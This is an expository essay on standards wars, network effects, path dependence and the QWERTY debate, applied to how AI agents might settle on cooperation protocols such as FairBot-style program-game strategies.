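# Standards wars, network effects and lock-in as precedents for AI cooperation protocols

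## Standards, network effects and cooperation protocols between AI agents

A standard is a shared specification that makes separately made products compatible, meaning that they work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives two examples, the thread size that lets a nut from one factory fit a bolt from another and the communication protocols that all internet devices share. The members of a formal body negotiate the text of some standards, while other specifications become standards only because so many people use them.

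The value of a standard depends on how many people use it. A good one with few users may be worth less to a newcomer than a mediocre one with many, so a technology that gets ahead early can be hard to displace, perhaps even by something better. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens, notably over QWERTY, the usual English-language keyboard layout. A similar question arises for AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation. Agents from different developers have begun to deal with one another and need a way to tell which others they can safely cooperate with. If one method spreads early, later agents may have to adopt it even if a better one exists.

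### Network effects, switching costs and standards wars

A product has a network effect if its value to each user rises as more people use it or something compatible with it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct from indirect effects. The telephone has a direct effect because each new subscriber is one more person the others can call. A games console has an indirect effect because studios write more games for a console with many owners, and every owner can then play them.

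Compatibility determines how far a network effect reaches. As Farrell and Simcoe point out, web pages open in competing browsers, so someone who picks an obscure browser loses little. But a game written for one console will not run on a rival console unless someone converts it, so a buyer benefits only from the network of the console they chose.

The installed base of a standard is the users and equipment already committed to it. For a game console, this means the consoles and games people already own. According to Klemperer, a large installed base helps a seller by making the product more useful now and by leading buyers to expect that others will keep choosing it, which gives them another reason to choose it themselves.

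A switching cost is the money, effort or compatibility a user gives up to change standards. Klemperer mentions the trouble of changing bank accounts and the time it takes to learn new software. Users also lose the network they leave behind. Someone who leaves a popular messaging app can learn another in an evening, but the friends who stay on the old app are a larger loss.

That loss can keep people on a standard even when all of them would like to move. Shalizi (1995), in the notebook entry *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, imagines that everyone would gain in the long run from a change of keyboard. A firm that switches alone pays for the change immediately, while its competitors pay nothing, and it loses the convenience of using what everyone else uses. So every firm keeps the old keyboard. This is lock-in, a state in which no user gains by switching alone, even if all might gain by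 switching together. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody benefits from changing only their own. When users fail to move to a new standard that would benefit them as a group, economists call it excess inertia. The opposite, which Klemperer calls excess momentum, is also possible in theory.

Small events may determine which standard people get locked in to. Klemperer writes that early adoptions influence later ones, so an accident or a clever promotion near the start can shape the outcome for a long time, and the first users' preferences count for more than those of later users. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) attribute lock-in to both switching costs and network effects, which can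 tie individual customers or whole markets to early choices.

Firms that expect lock-in have reason to fight over early users. In *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) define a standards war as a struggle between two new, incompatible technologies to become the de facto standard. Their examples include railway gauges in the American North and South, colour television and modems. Each side usually has a sponsor, a firm or body that owns or promotes the standard and can spend money to make it win. Sponsors offer early buyers low prices and announce products in advance, but buyers who fear choosing the losing standard may wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite research suggesting that buyers of 56K modems did so until the two camps agreed on a compromise protocol with elements of both designs. Other wars end with one winner or, as in video games, with two survivors.

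A standards war is only one route to compatibility. The parties may instead negotiate in a standards organisation or follow the lead of a dominant firm. They may also keep their separate standards and use a converter, a device or program that lets users of one standard work with users of another.

### Message protocols and cooperation protocols

Two kinds of protocol could become standard among AI agents. A message protocol sets how agents format and exchange requests. The best known are MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A, through which agents find one another and hand over tasks. A cooperation protocol is a rule by which an agent decides, from what it can verify about another agent, whether and on what terms to cooperate with it. Agents that share a message protocol may still need a cooperation protocol, just as two merchants who share a telephone line and a language may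 still need a rule for when to ship goods on credit.

Existing specifications deal almost entirely with messages. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a secure agent protocol, describes current designs as emphasizing finding other agents, exchanging messages and invoking tools. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) judged five specifications by what their texts define, not by what a developer could build on top. None defines voting, the recording of dissent or the referral of a decision to a human. Kang and Diponegoro study how a group of agents reaches a joint decision, but their distinction between what a protocol defines and what can be built on it also applies to whether two strangers should trust each other. A2A can carry a vote as a sealed payload without defining what a vote is, and it can carry a promise without any rule for when the recipient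 should believe it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses this freedom in a design where agents negotiate and resolve conflicts over A2A, although the A2A specification defines neither activity.

Verification is the harder half of the definition. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that receives a summary reading "Low Risk" from one of the agents it coordinates. Nothing in the protocol lets the coordinating agent demand proof of which data the other agent analysed. Some systems come closer to meeting the definition. One of Kang and Diponegoro's five, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a public registry of agents' reputations. The registry supplies evidence, but each agent would still need a rule for how good a reputation must be.

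### Program games

Game theorists have a simple model in which cooperation protocols appear in pure form. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells the story with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by keeping his own disk closed while the other opens his. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

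| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The game is played only once, so neither player can punish the other in a later round. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

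In a program game, each player submits a program that plays the dilemma on their behalf and can read the other player's program before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count software code, the weights of an AI model, company bylaws and national constitutions as programs, so long as the other side can inspect them. AI agents can also play the game with actual code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write Python programs that received each other's source code.

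Tennenholtz's solution is a program that reads its partner's program, cooperates if the text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the program game, though not of the underlying dilemma.

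The copy-only program's weakness is that it recognises only its own text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that it would defect against a version of itself with a single added comment, which does not affect how the program runs. In a population of such programs, every small edit creates a new group that defects against all the others.

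*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, since each needs a proof about the other, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The result follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic that applies to formal systems that include the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true", it can prove A itself. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If A has a proof, FairBot will find it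 and cooperate, which makes A true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove A. Both programs therefore find a proof of A and cooperate.

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking software Lean to verify that a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperates with itself, provided the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages.

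Now let one player submit the copy-only program and the other FairBot. The copy-only program finds a text that differs from its own, and defects. FairBot looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate; since the partner will in fact defect, no such proof exists, and FairBot defects as well. Each player has chosen a program that cooperates with its own kind and that nobody can exploit, and each ends up with 1. Seen as a choice between the two programs, the game looks like this:

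| | Partner submits copy-only | Partner submits FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy-only** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The dilemma has turned into a coordination game, which is how Farrell and Simcoe model the choice of a technical standard, though in their version the parties may also disagree about which standard they prefer. Choosing a program is partly choosing a standard, because a player does well by submitting the same program as the partner. If agents meet at random, FairBot earns more on average than the copy-only program when over half the population runs FairBot, and less when under half does.

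The copy-only program is an extreme case, and not every pair of programs clashes in this way. Oesterheld examined four more flexible programs, including FairBot, and proved that any two of them cooperate if their settings are right. With the wrong settings, a pair can fail to cooperate. For example, one of the four cooperates outright with some small probability, say 10%, and otherwise runs its partner's program and copies the result, so it defects against an unconditional defector 90% of the time. Another, PrudentBot, cooperates only with partners that it can prove defect often enough against unconditional defectors. If the required rate is 95%, the first program falls short and PrudentBot defects against it.

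Cooperative strategies can also clash without formal proofs or exact text. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in plain English and had a language model apply each to the text of the others. In every encounter, one player held a sum of money and either split it equally or kept it all. One strategy shared only with cooperators that were not indiscriminately generous, on the grounds that indiscriminate givers sustain exploiters. Another treated each player as that player would treat an unconditional giver. Each shared with copies of itself, but both kept everything when paired with each other, because each norm punishes what the other requires. A plain reciprocator, which shared with anyone who would share with it, cooperated with both.

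Agents with a common goal can fail when their conventions differ, even if each convention works on its own. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to the left, as in India. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment provides little evidence about agents that have time to talk, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems improve.

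### The lock-in argument

If cooperation protocols behave like standards, what economists say about standards might apply to them. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. A cooperation protocol is worth more to an agent the more other agents use it.
2. Which protocol leads early depends partly on timing and chance.
3. Once one protocol leads, replacing it costs any single party more than that party gains.
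4. The early leader may be worse than an available alternative.

It follows that an early choice could leave AI agents with a worse cooperation protocol for a long time.

The conclusion is about what could happen, and it depends on every premise. Without network effects, each agent could use whatever protocol suited it. If merit alone decided which protocol took the early lead, we would have little reason to regret the result. If a single party could profit by switching, a bad leading protocol would lose its users one by one. And lock-in to the best available protocol would do no harm, at least until a better one appeared.

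A small example with the two programs satisfies all four premises. Suppose the copy-only program happened to spread first and nine in ten agents now run it. If agents meet at random, one that runs it earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, while one that runs FairBot earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A developer who switches to FairBot alone loses more than half of the agent's points. Yet the copy-only program is worse, because fixing even one bug in an agent's copy stops it from cooperating with unpatched copies. If all the developers switched to FairBot together, their agents would earn 3 points at every meeting, and rewriting the code would not by itself end the cooperation.

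## How a worse standard can win: models and laboratory tests

The example of the copy-only program and FairBot began with nine in ten agents already running the worse program. It didn't explain how that program came to lead, or whether developers who could see the problem would stay with it. Economic models from the 1980s bear on both questions. They show how buyers' expectations, or the order in which adopters happen to arrive, can determine which standard wins, and how users decide whether to leave an old one. Later experiments with people in similar situations had mixed results.

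### Expectations that come true

Someone who buys a games console cares how many other people will own one next year, and has to guess. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled a market in which all buyers guess before they buy. Buyers share an expectation of how many customers each firm will have. Firms take this expectation as given and decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take everything on offer. Katz and Shapiro count the outcome as an equilibrium, which they call a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium, only if each firm ends up with the number of customers that buyers expected.

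A buyer in the model will pay up to r + v(y) for a product. Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer without any network, which varies from buyer to buyer, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that buyers expect to have y users. This extra value is the same for everyone and grows with y, though more and more slowly.

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell equally good but incompatible products that cost nothing to produce. Without the network benefit, the product is worth 12 to the keenest buyers, and this value falls by 1 with each unit sold. A network with y users adds v(y) to the product's value for each of them, which is 15 with 9 users and 20 with 16. If the two firms sell z units in total, a firm whose network has y users can therefore charge 12 − z + v(y).

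Suppose everyone expects A to have 16 customers and B to have none. If A sells x units, it can charge 12 − x + 20, and its revenue of x(32 − x) is highest when x is 16. So A sells 16 units at a price of 16. B could charge only 12 − 16 + 0 = −4 for its first unit, so it would have to pay people to take its product. B stays out of the market, as everyone expected.

If buyers instead expect B to have the 16 customers, B wins the market by the same calculation. If they expect each firm to have 9 customers, each can charge 12 − 18 + 15 = 9 and does best by selling 9 units, so that expectation also comes true. The products and costs are identical in all three cases.

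Katz and Shapiro give the exact condition under which one firm can have the whole market. In this example, a network of 12 users must be worth at least as much to each user as the keenest buyers would pay for the product by itself, which is 12. The condition is easier to meet when network effects are strong or when people have little use for the product by itself.

Katz and Shapiro assume that the products are equally good, but the same reasoning shows that expectations can keep a worse product dominant if it is not too much worse. If B improved its product so that everybody would pay 3 more for it, but buyers still expected A to get all the customers, B would have to pay its first buyer 1 to take the product, so it would stay out. If the improvement were worth more than 4, B could sell at a profit even to buyers who expected nobody to join them, and the expectation that B would fail could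 no longer come true.

If A's and B's products work together, buyers don't have to guess which will attract more users, because only the total number matters to them. Katz and Shapiro find a single equilibrium in that case, with higher total sales than in any outcome without full compatibility. The firm with the larger network may still refuse to make its products compatible, because it would lose customers to its rival.

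### Leaving an old standard

The buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model are not yet committed to a standard, but users of an established one must decide whether to leave it. In *The Economics of Networks*, Economides explains Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 model of this choice. Suppose two firms each earn 3 while both use the old standard, and would each earn 5 if both used the new one. If only one firm switches, it earns 1 and the firm still on the old standard earns 2.

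If the firms had to choose at the same moment, both might stay with the old standard, an outcome called excess inertia, because a firm that moved alone would drop from 3 to 1. Usually, however, one firm can move first. It does so because it knows that its partner will then choose between 2 and 5, and will follow. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms. The last one would follow if all the others had moved, so the one before it can safely move too, and so on back to the first. When all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do, they all switch.

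The chain can break when firms are unsure whether others would follow. Farrell and Saloner model this with two periods and firms that differ in how much they value the change. Each firm can switch in either period but cannot switch back. Some would never switch and others switch at once, but those in between wait to see whether another firm goes first. With the payoffs above, suppose each firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the other would follow it. Moving first then brings 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 on average, while waiting brings at least 3. If both firms are in this position, neither moves, although each would have followed the other.

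A conversation would solve that problem, because a firm that is willing to follow has every reason to say so. It would help less with the problem in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), where the new standard must spread gradually through a market with an installed base. Early adopters bear an unfair share of the burden because they are incompatible with nearly everyone for a while. If the first adopter lost 5 so that twenty later ones could gain 2 each, the group would come out 35 ahead, but the first adopter would have no reason to start.

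Newcomers can also adopt a new standard when the installed base loses more than they gain. Suppose ten newcomers each gain 1 by choosing a new standard, and fifty owners of old equipment each lose 0.5 because the newcomers do not join them. The newcomers gain 10 in total and the owners lose 25, but the newcomers still choose the new standard because they consider only their own gain. Farrell and Saloner call the owners "stranded" and the rush to the new standard "excess momentum." A market can therefore switch too readily as well as too slowly, so a standard's long survival does not by itself show excess inertia.

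### Adopters who arrive in random order

Luck plays no part in these models, but it is central to Arthur's (1983) *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Arthur later developed this working paper into a 1989 article that economists often cite as the basic model of lock-in.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half start out preferring A and half B. Suppose, for example, that adopters value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Arthur has in mind technologies that improve with use, such as aircraft, whose designers learn from hours in the air.

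The first arrivals take their favourites. If A gets 15 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 1.5 points, less than the 2 points by which the B-lovers prefer B, so they still choose B. Once A leads by more than 20, they choose A as well. Every new arrival then adds to A's lead, and B never gets another adopter. This threshold is the preference gap divided by the value of one more adopter, 2/0.1. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, derives it in general form.

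Until somebody is won over in this way, A's lead follows a random walk. It rises by one when an A-lover arrives and falls by one when a B-lover does, each with a probability of one half. The walk stops at +21 or −21, and it is certain to reach one of them eventually. From an even start, each technology is equally likely to win. The contest lasts 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals on average, if indifferent adopters stick to their favourite. A small lead gained by chance shifts the odds. If A leads by 7, its chance of taking the whole market is (21 + 7)/42, or two in three.

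An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order in which people arrived could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people use them, such as hydroelectric power, which has to use less suitable sites as it expands. In his model, two such technologies each end up with half the market, whatever order people arrive in.

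A and B are equally good overall in this example. Suppose instead that the B-lovers value B at 11 rather than 10, which makes B better on average. A then needs a lead of more than 30 to win over the B-lovers, while B still needs a lead of more than 20 to win over the A-lovers. The barriers are therefore at +31 and −21, and A, the worse technology, takes the market with a probability of 21/52, or about 40%.

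Arthur also describes a case in which adopters are identical and luck plays no part. One technology starts out better, but the other improves faster with use, as in the following payoffs.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| **Payoff from B** | 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 28 |

The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 8. For the second adopter, A is worth 10.1 and B is still worth 8, so the second picks A too, and so does everyone after that. The first hundred adopters earn 1,495 points in total, but they would have earned 1,790 if they had all chosen B. Each adopter still picked the option that was worth more to them when they chose.

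### What these results depend on

Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology or can set its price. This matters because a sponsor of B could otherwise pay the first adopter in the table 2 points to choose B, the second 1.8 and so on. After ten adopters, B would be worth 10, as much as an unused A, and the sponsor could stop paying. It would have spent 11 points to secure a technology worth 295 points more than A to the first hundred users.

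The sponsor must pay much more if it waits. Once a hundred people have adopted A, the next adopter would get 20 points from A and 8 from B. Before B can compete, the sponsor must pay 12 points to that person and something to each of the next fifty-nine, for a total of 366. Arthur draws a similar conclusion about government subsidies. Once a technology is locked in, small subsidies have no effect, but large ones can tip the whole market to the other side.

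His adopters also have no reason to look ahead. They must choose as soon as their old equipment wears out, so they cannot wait for a technology to improve, and their benefit depends only on earlier adopters. This may fairly describe someone who buys a machine whose design is fixed on the day of purchase, but it fits a communication standard badly, because its users also benefit from everyone who joins later. Arthur acknowledges this and adds that expectations then matter, and that even a poorly founded one can become self-fulfilling. He thought one technology would still take the whole market in most such cases, and expectations would make the market even more unstable. But people who can form expectations together could also settle on the better standard, since any of the expectations in Katz and Shapiro's market could come true.

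Returns must also keep rising for long enough. If the bonus in the first example stopped growing after fifteen adopters, it could never exceed 1.5, so each type would go on choosing its favourite and both technologies would survive. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market when the gains from experience run out.

It is hard to say how many real cases meet these conditions. A reader who commented on Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, complained that models like Arthur's and Farrell and Saloner's need very specific assumptions about initial benefits and the strength of network effects, and that the people who cite QWERTY and similar cases never show that those assumptions hold. The complaint is broadly fair to Arthur's own paper. He cites econometric evidence of rising returns for American railway freight, but he relies on engineering comparisons for the steam car,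 which he thinks might have rivalled the petrol car if engineers had developed it as far. He does not estimate how quickly either car improved with use or how large a lead would have been decisive.

Arthur thought that the most common real case of lock-in fits none of his models. People choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and their other equipment depend on it. He gives the programming language FORTRAN and American colour television as examples. This kind of lock-in can happen without an early accident or a mistaken choice.

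### Tests with human subjects

Historical cases are hard to judge because people disagree about which technology was better. In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide which is better, as Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did in a 2009 experiment with eighty participants. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, has summarised the experiment. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) describes it in detail and reports a repeat of it.

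Each market had four players, two of one type and two of another. One can think of them as two buyers and two sellers. In every period each player chose one of two platforms and paid a fee to use it. Players earned more if players of the other type chose the same platform, and usually less if the other player of their own type did, just as a seller wants many buyers and few competitors. In one version the better platform cost 2 points and the worse one cost 5. After the fee, a player earned:

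| Others on the player's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type, no competitor | 7 | 5 |
| One of the other type and the competitor | 4 | 2 |
| Both of the other type, no competitor | 10 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 7 |

If all four players are on the worse platform, each earns 7. A player who leaves alone earns 1, although all four would earn 9 if they left together. So the game contains the trap that the lock-in argument describes.

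In Hossain and Morgan's laboratory experiment, each market lasted 15 periods. Players could use only one platform for the first five, in most cases the worse one, and were free to choose for the last ten. Each participant played in three markets. All sixty markets tipped to a single platform, never the worse one. Even when the better platform arrived late and charged a higher fee, it had 90% of the players after four periods. When the worse platform arrived late, it attracted some players for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY-like outcomes lies mostly "in the minds of theorists".

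The economist Tyler Cowen agreed, and wrote in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* that the theory should probably be abandoned. Bozzo (2009) replied that the experiment does not test Arthur's model. The same four people choose again in every period, so no random order of arrival can tip the market. Payoffs depend only on who is on a platform in the current period, so a platform does not improve as adoptions accumulate. Bozzo is right about both differences, which make the experiment a poor test of Arthur. But he is wrong to treat the game as having a single equilibrium. Heggedal and Helland count three, including the one where everyone uses the worse platform. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether people can escape a self-fulfilling expectation, and it shows that they can when they are in groups of four, see the payoffs and choose again every period.

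Heggedal and Helland tested how robust that finding was with 108 students at a Norwegian business school. The 48 who played with the original payoffs behaved much like the Hong Kong participants. Where the worse platform had the head start and the higher fee, the better platform's share stayed above 80% from the ninth period on whenever players had a choice.

For the other 60 students, Heggedal and Helland changed one number in each payoff table. In the table above, they raised the payoff from 8 to 19 for a player who is on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor. Under standard theory, this should make no difference. The change does not alter any player's best response to what the others do, and the situation cannot last, because the absent competitor is earning 1 elsewhere and would get 7 by joining. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30% in the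 last ten of the session's 45 periods. In 11 of the 15 markets that finished with altered payoffs, the four players never all chose the better platform in the same period.

Heggedal and Helland found that a simple rule fits the data: people repeat choices that have earned them high payoffs. A player who once earned 19 on the worse platform tends to go back there. Game theorists might instead put this down to caution, since a player who is unsure what others will do may prefer the platform that is safer on average. But in one of the two altered tables the better platform was also the safer one, and coordination broke down there too.

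Unlike Hossain and Morgan, they also found that a head start helped. In the final markets with altered payoffs, the better platform averaged 51% of the players when it had opened first and 24% when the worse one had opened first. With the original payoffs, the figures were 99% and 93%. Each average comes from only four or five markets. The early platform's price also differed between the groups, though neither team found that fees mattered.

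Heggedal and Helland point out that none of this amounts to lock-in. With altered payoffs, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The groups settled on neither the better platform nor the worse one.

Other experiments come closer to a market with an installed base. In *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller*, Chakravarty (2003) had two groups of buyers, one after the other, choose between incompatible technologies. The buyers behaved roughly as theory predicts, but the sellers took little advantage of their installed bases. *Product adoption and pricing with network externalities* reports experiments on the same model. When one technology had built a strong network among the first buyers, over 80% of the later buyers also chose it, although it was usually more expensive. People evidently pay for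 a larger network, which may be worth the extra money, so the technology is not necessarily a bad choice.

*Adoption of a New Payment Method*, by Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, reports the clearest laboratory case of people staying with a worse standard. Participants played buyers and sellers who could adopt a new payment method that cost less per transaction, but sellers had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. Total costs would have been lowest if everyone had switched. Some groups did switch and others stayed with the old method, depending on the size of the fee and on what buyers and sellers chose to do. A switching cost was enough to produce the inertia that Hossain and Morgan had looked for but not found.

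### Consequences for premises 2 and 3

Premise 2 of the lock-in argument is that timing and chance partly decide which cooperation protocol leads early. Arthur's model makes this plausible for protocols of similar merit. It gives less reason to expect that luck alone will put a much worse protocol ahead, because a large enough difference in quality outweighs any lead that chance is likely to produce. The case with identical adopters is more worrying, because the option that is better at first wins and the one that would have been better later is never adopted. The copy-only program might spread this way. A developer can write it in a few lines, whereas FairBot has to search for proofs, so the first developers to need a cooperation protocol could have good reasons to choose copy-only.

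Premise 3 is that any single party would lose more than it gained by replacing the leader. This was true in all of Hossain and Morgan's markets that began on the worse platform, where a player who left alone would have earned 1 point instead of 7 or 8. The players still switched to the better platform, because several of them moved at once. When Heggedal and Helland's students first had a free choice, about 60 to 65% picked the better platform in three of the four payoff tables. So premise 3 is not enough to keep a bad protocol in place unless each party also doubts that the others will move.

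Developers of AI agents may have more reason for such doubt than students in a laboratory. Each student could see from the payoff table which platform was better, and knew that the other three had the same information. A developer considering a switch from the copy-only program to FairBot has to judge whether FairBot is safer against partners that nobody has met yet, and then guess whether thousands of other developers agree. In Farrell and Saloner's model, this kind of uncertainty can keep everyone on the old standard even if they would all rather leave. But developers can talk to one another, which Heggedal and Helland's students were not allowed to do.

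## QWERTY and the dispute over inferior standards

Premise 4 of the lock-in argument is that an early leader may be worse than an available alternative. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard layout. Its best-known rival is the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in 1936. Most major operating systems now include Dvorak, according to Wikipedia's *Dvorak keyboard layout*, but QWERTY remains the standard.

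People who call QWERTY inferior may mean that it was worse than its rivals when typists settled on it in the 1890s, that it is worse now, or that it would be worth replacing. These claims need different evidence, because a layout that was excellent in the 1890s could be poor today, and even a poor layout might not be worth replacing.

### David's account

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years improving the machine with his backer, James Densmore. The typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce jamming. Remington, an arms maker, took over production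 in 1873 and brought the layout close to its present form.

The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers were offering other layouts. Two successful machines without typebars, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used the Ideal keyboard, which had the letters DHIATENSOR in one row. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well, although these machines had no typebars to jam.

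David argues that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning, had three consequences that together locked the industry into QWERTY.

- A typist's skill and an office's machine were worth little unless they matched. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Offices bought the machines and typists chose their own training, so nobody decided for the system as a whole.
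- Costs fell as one layout spread. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each QWERTY typist made such a machine easier to staff.
- Investments in skill were hard to reverse. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change a keyboard more and more cheaply. So the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* finds the same conditions in railways, where a new line benefits from using the same gauge as neighbouring lines and converting an old line is expensive.

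David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system included Dvorak typists' speed records and US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which the gain from Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also mentioned an Apple advertisement promising 20% to 40% faster typing. He added that a single story could not show how often industries standardize on the wrong system.

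In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboard layouts. They reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

### Was QWERTY worse at the start?

The best evidence on this came later, from the economist Neil Kay, who examined the typewriter's mechanism in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011). The machine's 44 typebars hung in a circle, and each key swung one of them up against the paper. Two typebars were most likely to jam if they were neighbours and the typist struck one straight after the other. Eighteen typebars carried numbers and punctuation, which could separate some of the 26 letters but not all of them, so some letters had to hang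 side by side.

According to an old story, Sholes took a list of common letter pairs and moved those letters apart. Kay shows that such a list would hardly have helped. Placing the typebars at random would separate all of the dozen most common pairs more than half the time, and an alphabetical keyboard separates them too. But it hangs L next to U and O next to Y, pairs that are too rare for a short list but common enough to cause trouble. In QWERTY, letters whose typebars hang side by side, such as F and V or G and B, almost never follow one another in English.

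Kay then counted how often neighbouring letters occur together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) gives the figure for Dvorak on the same text. Kay repeated the test with Dickens and a slightly later Remington in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013).

| Layout | Jam-prone pairs in *Life on the Mississippi* | Jam-prone pairs in *A Tale of Two Cities* |
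|---|---|---|
| **QWERTY** | 146 | 158 |
| **Dvorak** | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| **Alphabetical** | 5,599 | 9,649 |

In Twain's book, a QWERTY typist would have met a risky pair about once every 1,000 words, and a Dvorak typist about once every 60. The comparison is a little unfair to Dvorak, who designed his layout decades later for other machines, and it assumes Sholes's linkage between keys and typebars. Still, the difference makes it very hard to believe that QWERTY was a poor choice for its original typewriter.

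Galbraith and Kay read about 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers and found little direct evidence of whether Sholes put rare letter pairs together on purpose. The inventors wrote often about typing speed, which contradicts the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, but they wrote almost nothing about the layout. Galbraith and Kay interpret this silence as secrecy. Sholes could not patent the general idea of putting rare pairs together, and a patent on the layout would have revealed the idea to competitors. His 1878 patent includes a drawing of the keyboard but does not claim the arrangement of the letters.

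Inventors who thought the layout was a minor detail would also have written little about it. In one of the few letters that mention it, from November 1872, Densmore had just typed his second letter on the changed keyboard and judged that the change made "but little or no difference". The counts and the European versions of the keyboard are better evidence of design than the correspondence. In the English layout, the typebar for Z hangs between those for A and S. Kay found that this would have produced 3,375 risky pairs in an Italian novel, which is full of words like *piazza*. The Italian layout has W in that place, which reduces the number to 3. The German layout has Y there, a letter that German hardly uses.

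Galbraith and Kay go further and call QWERTY near-optimal, partly because it also makes typists alternate between hands. They tried ten other arrangements that kept rare pairs together, and none did better. Ten is a small sample of the possible arrangements, and they concede that only a full search could settle the matter.

None of this compares QWERTY with the Ideal keyboard, the rival that typists of the 1890s could have chosen. David calls the Ideal more sensible but cites no typing test. QWERTY's main advantage did not apply to machines without typebars, but most typists did not use such machines. Typewriters that worked like Sholes's were common well into the 1890s, and Remington made them until 1915, so QWERTY still solved a real problem for many users when the industry settled on it.

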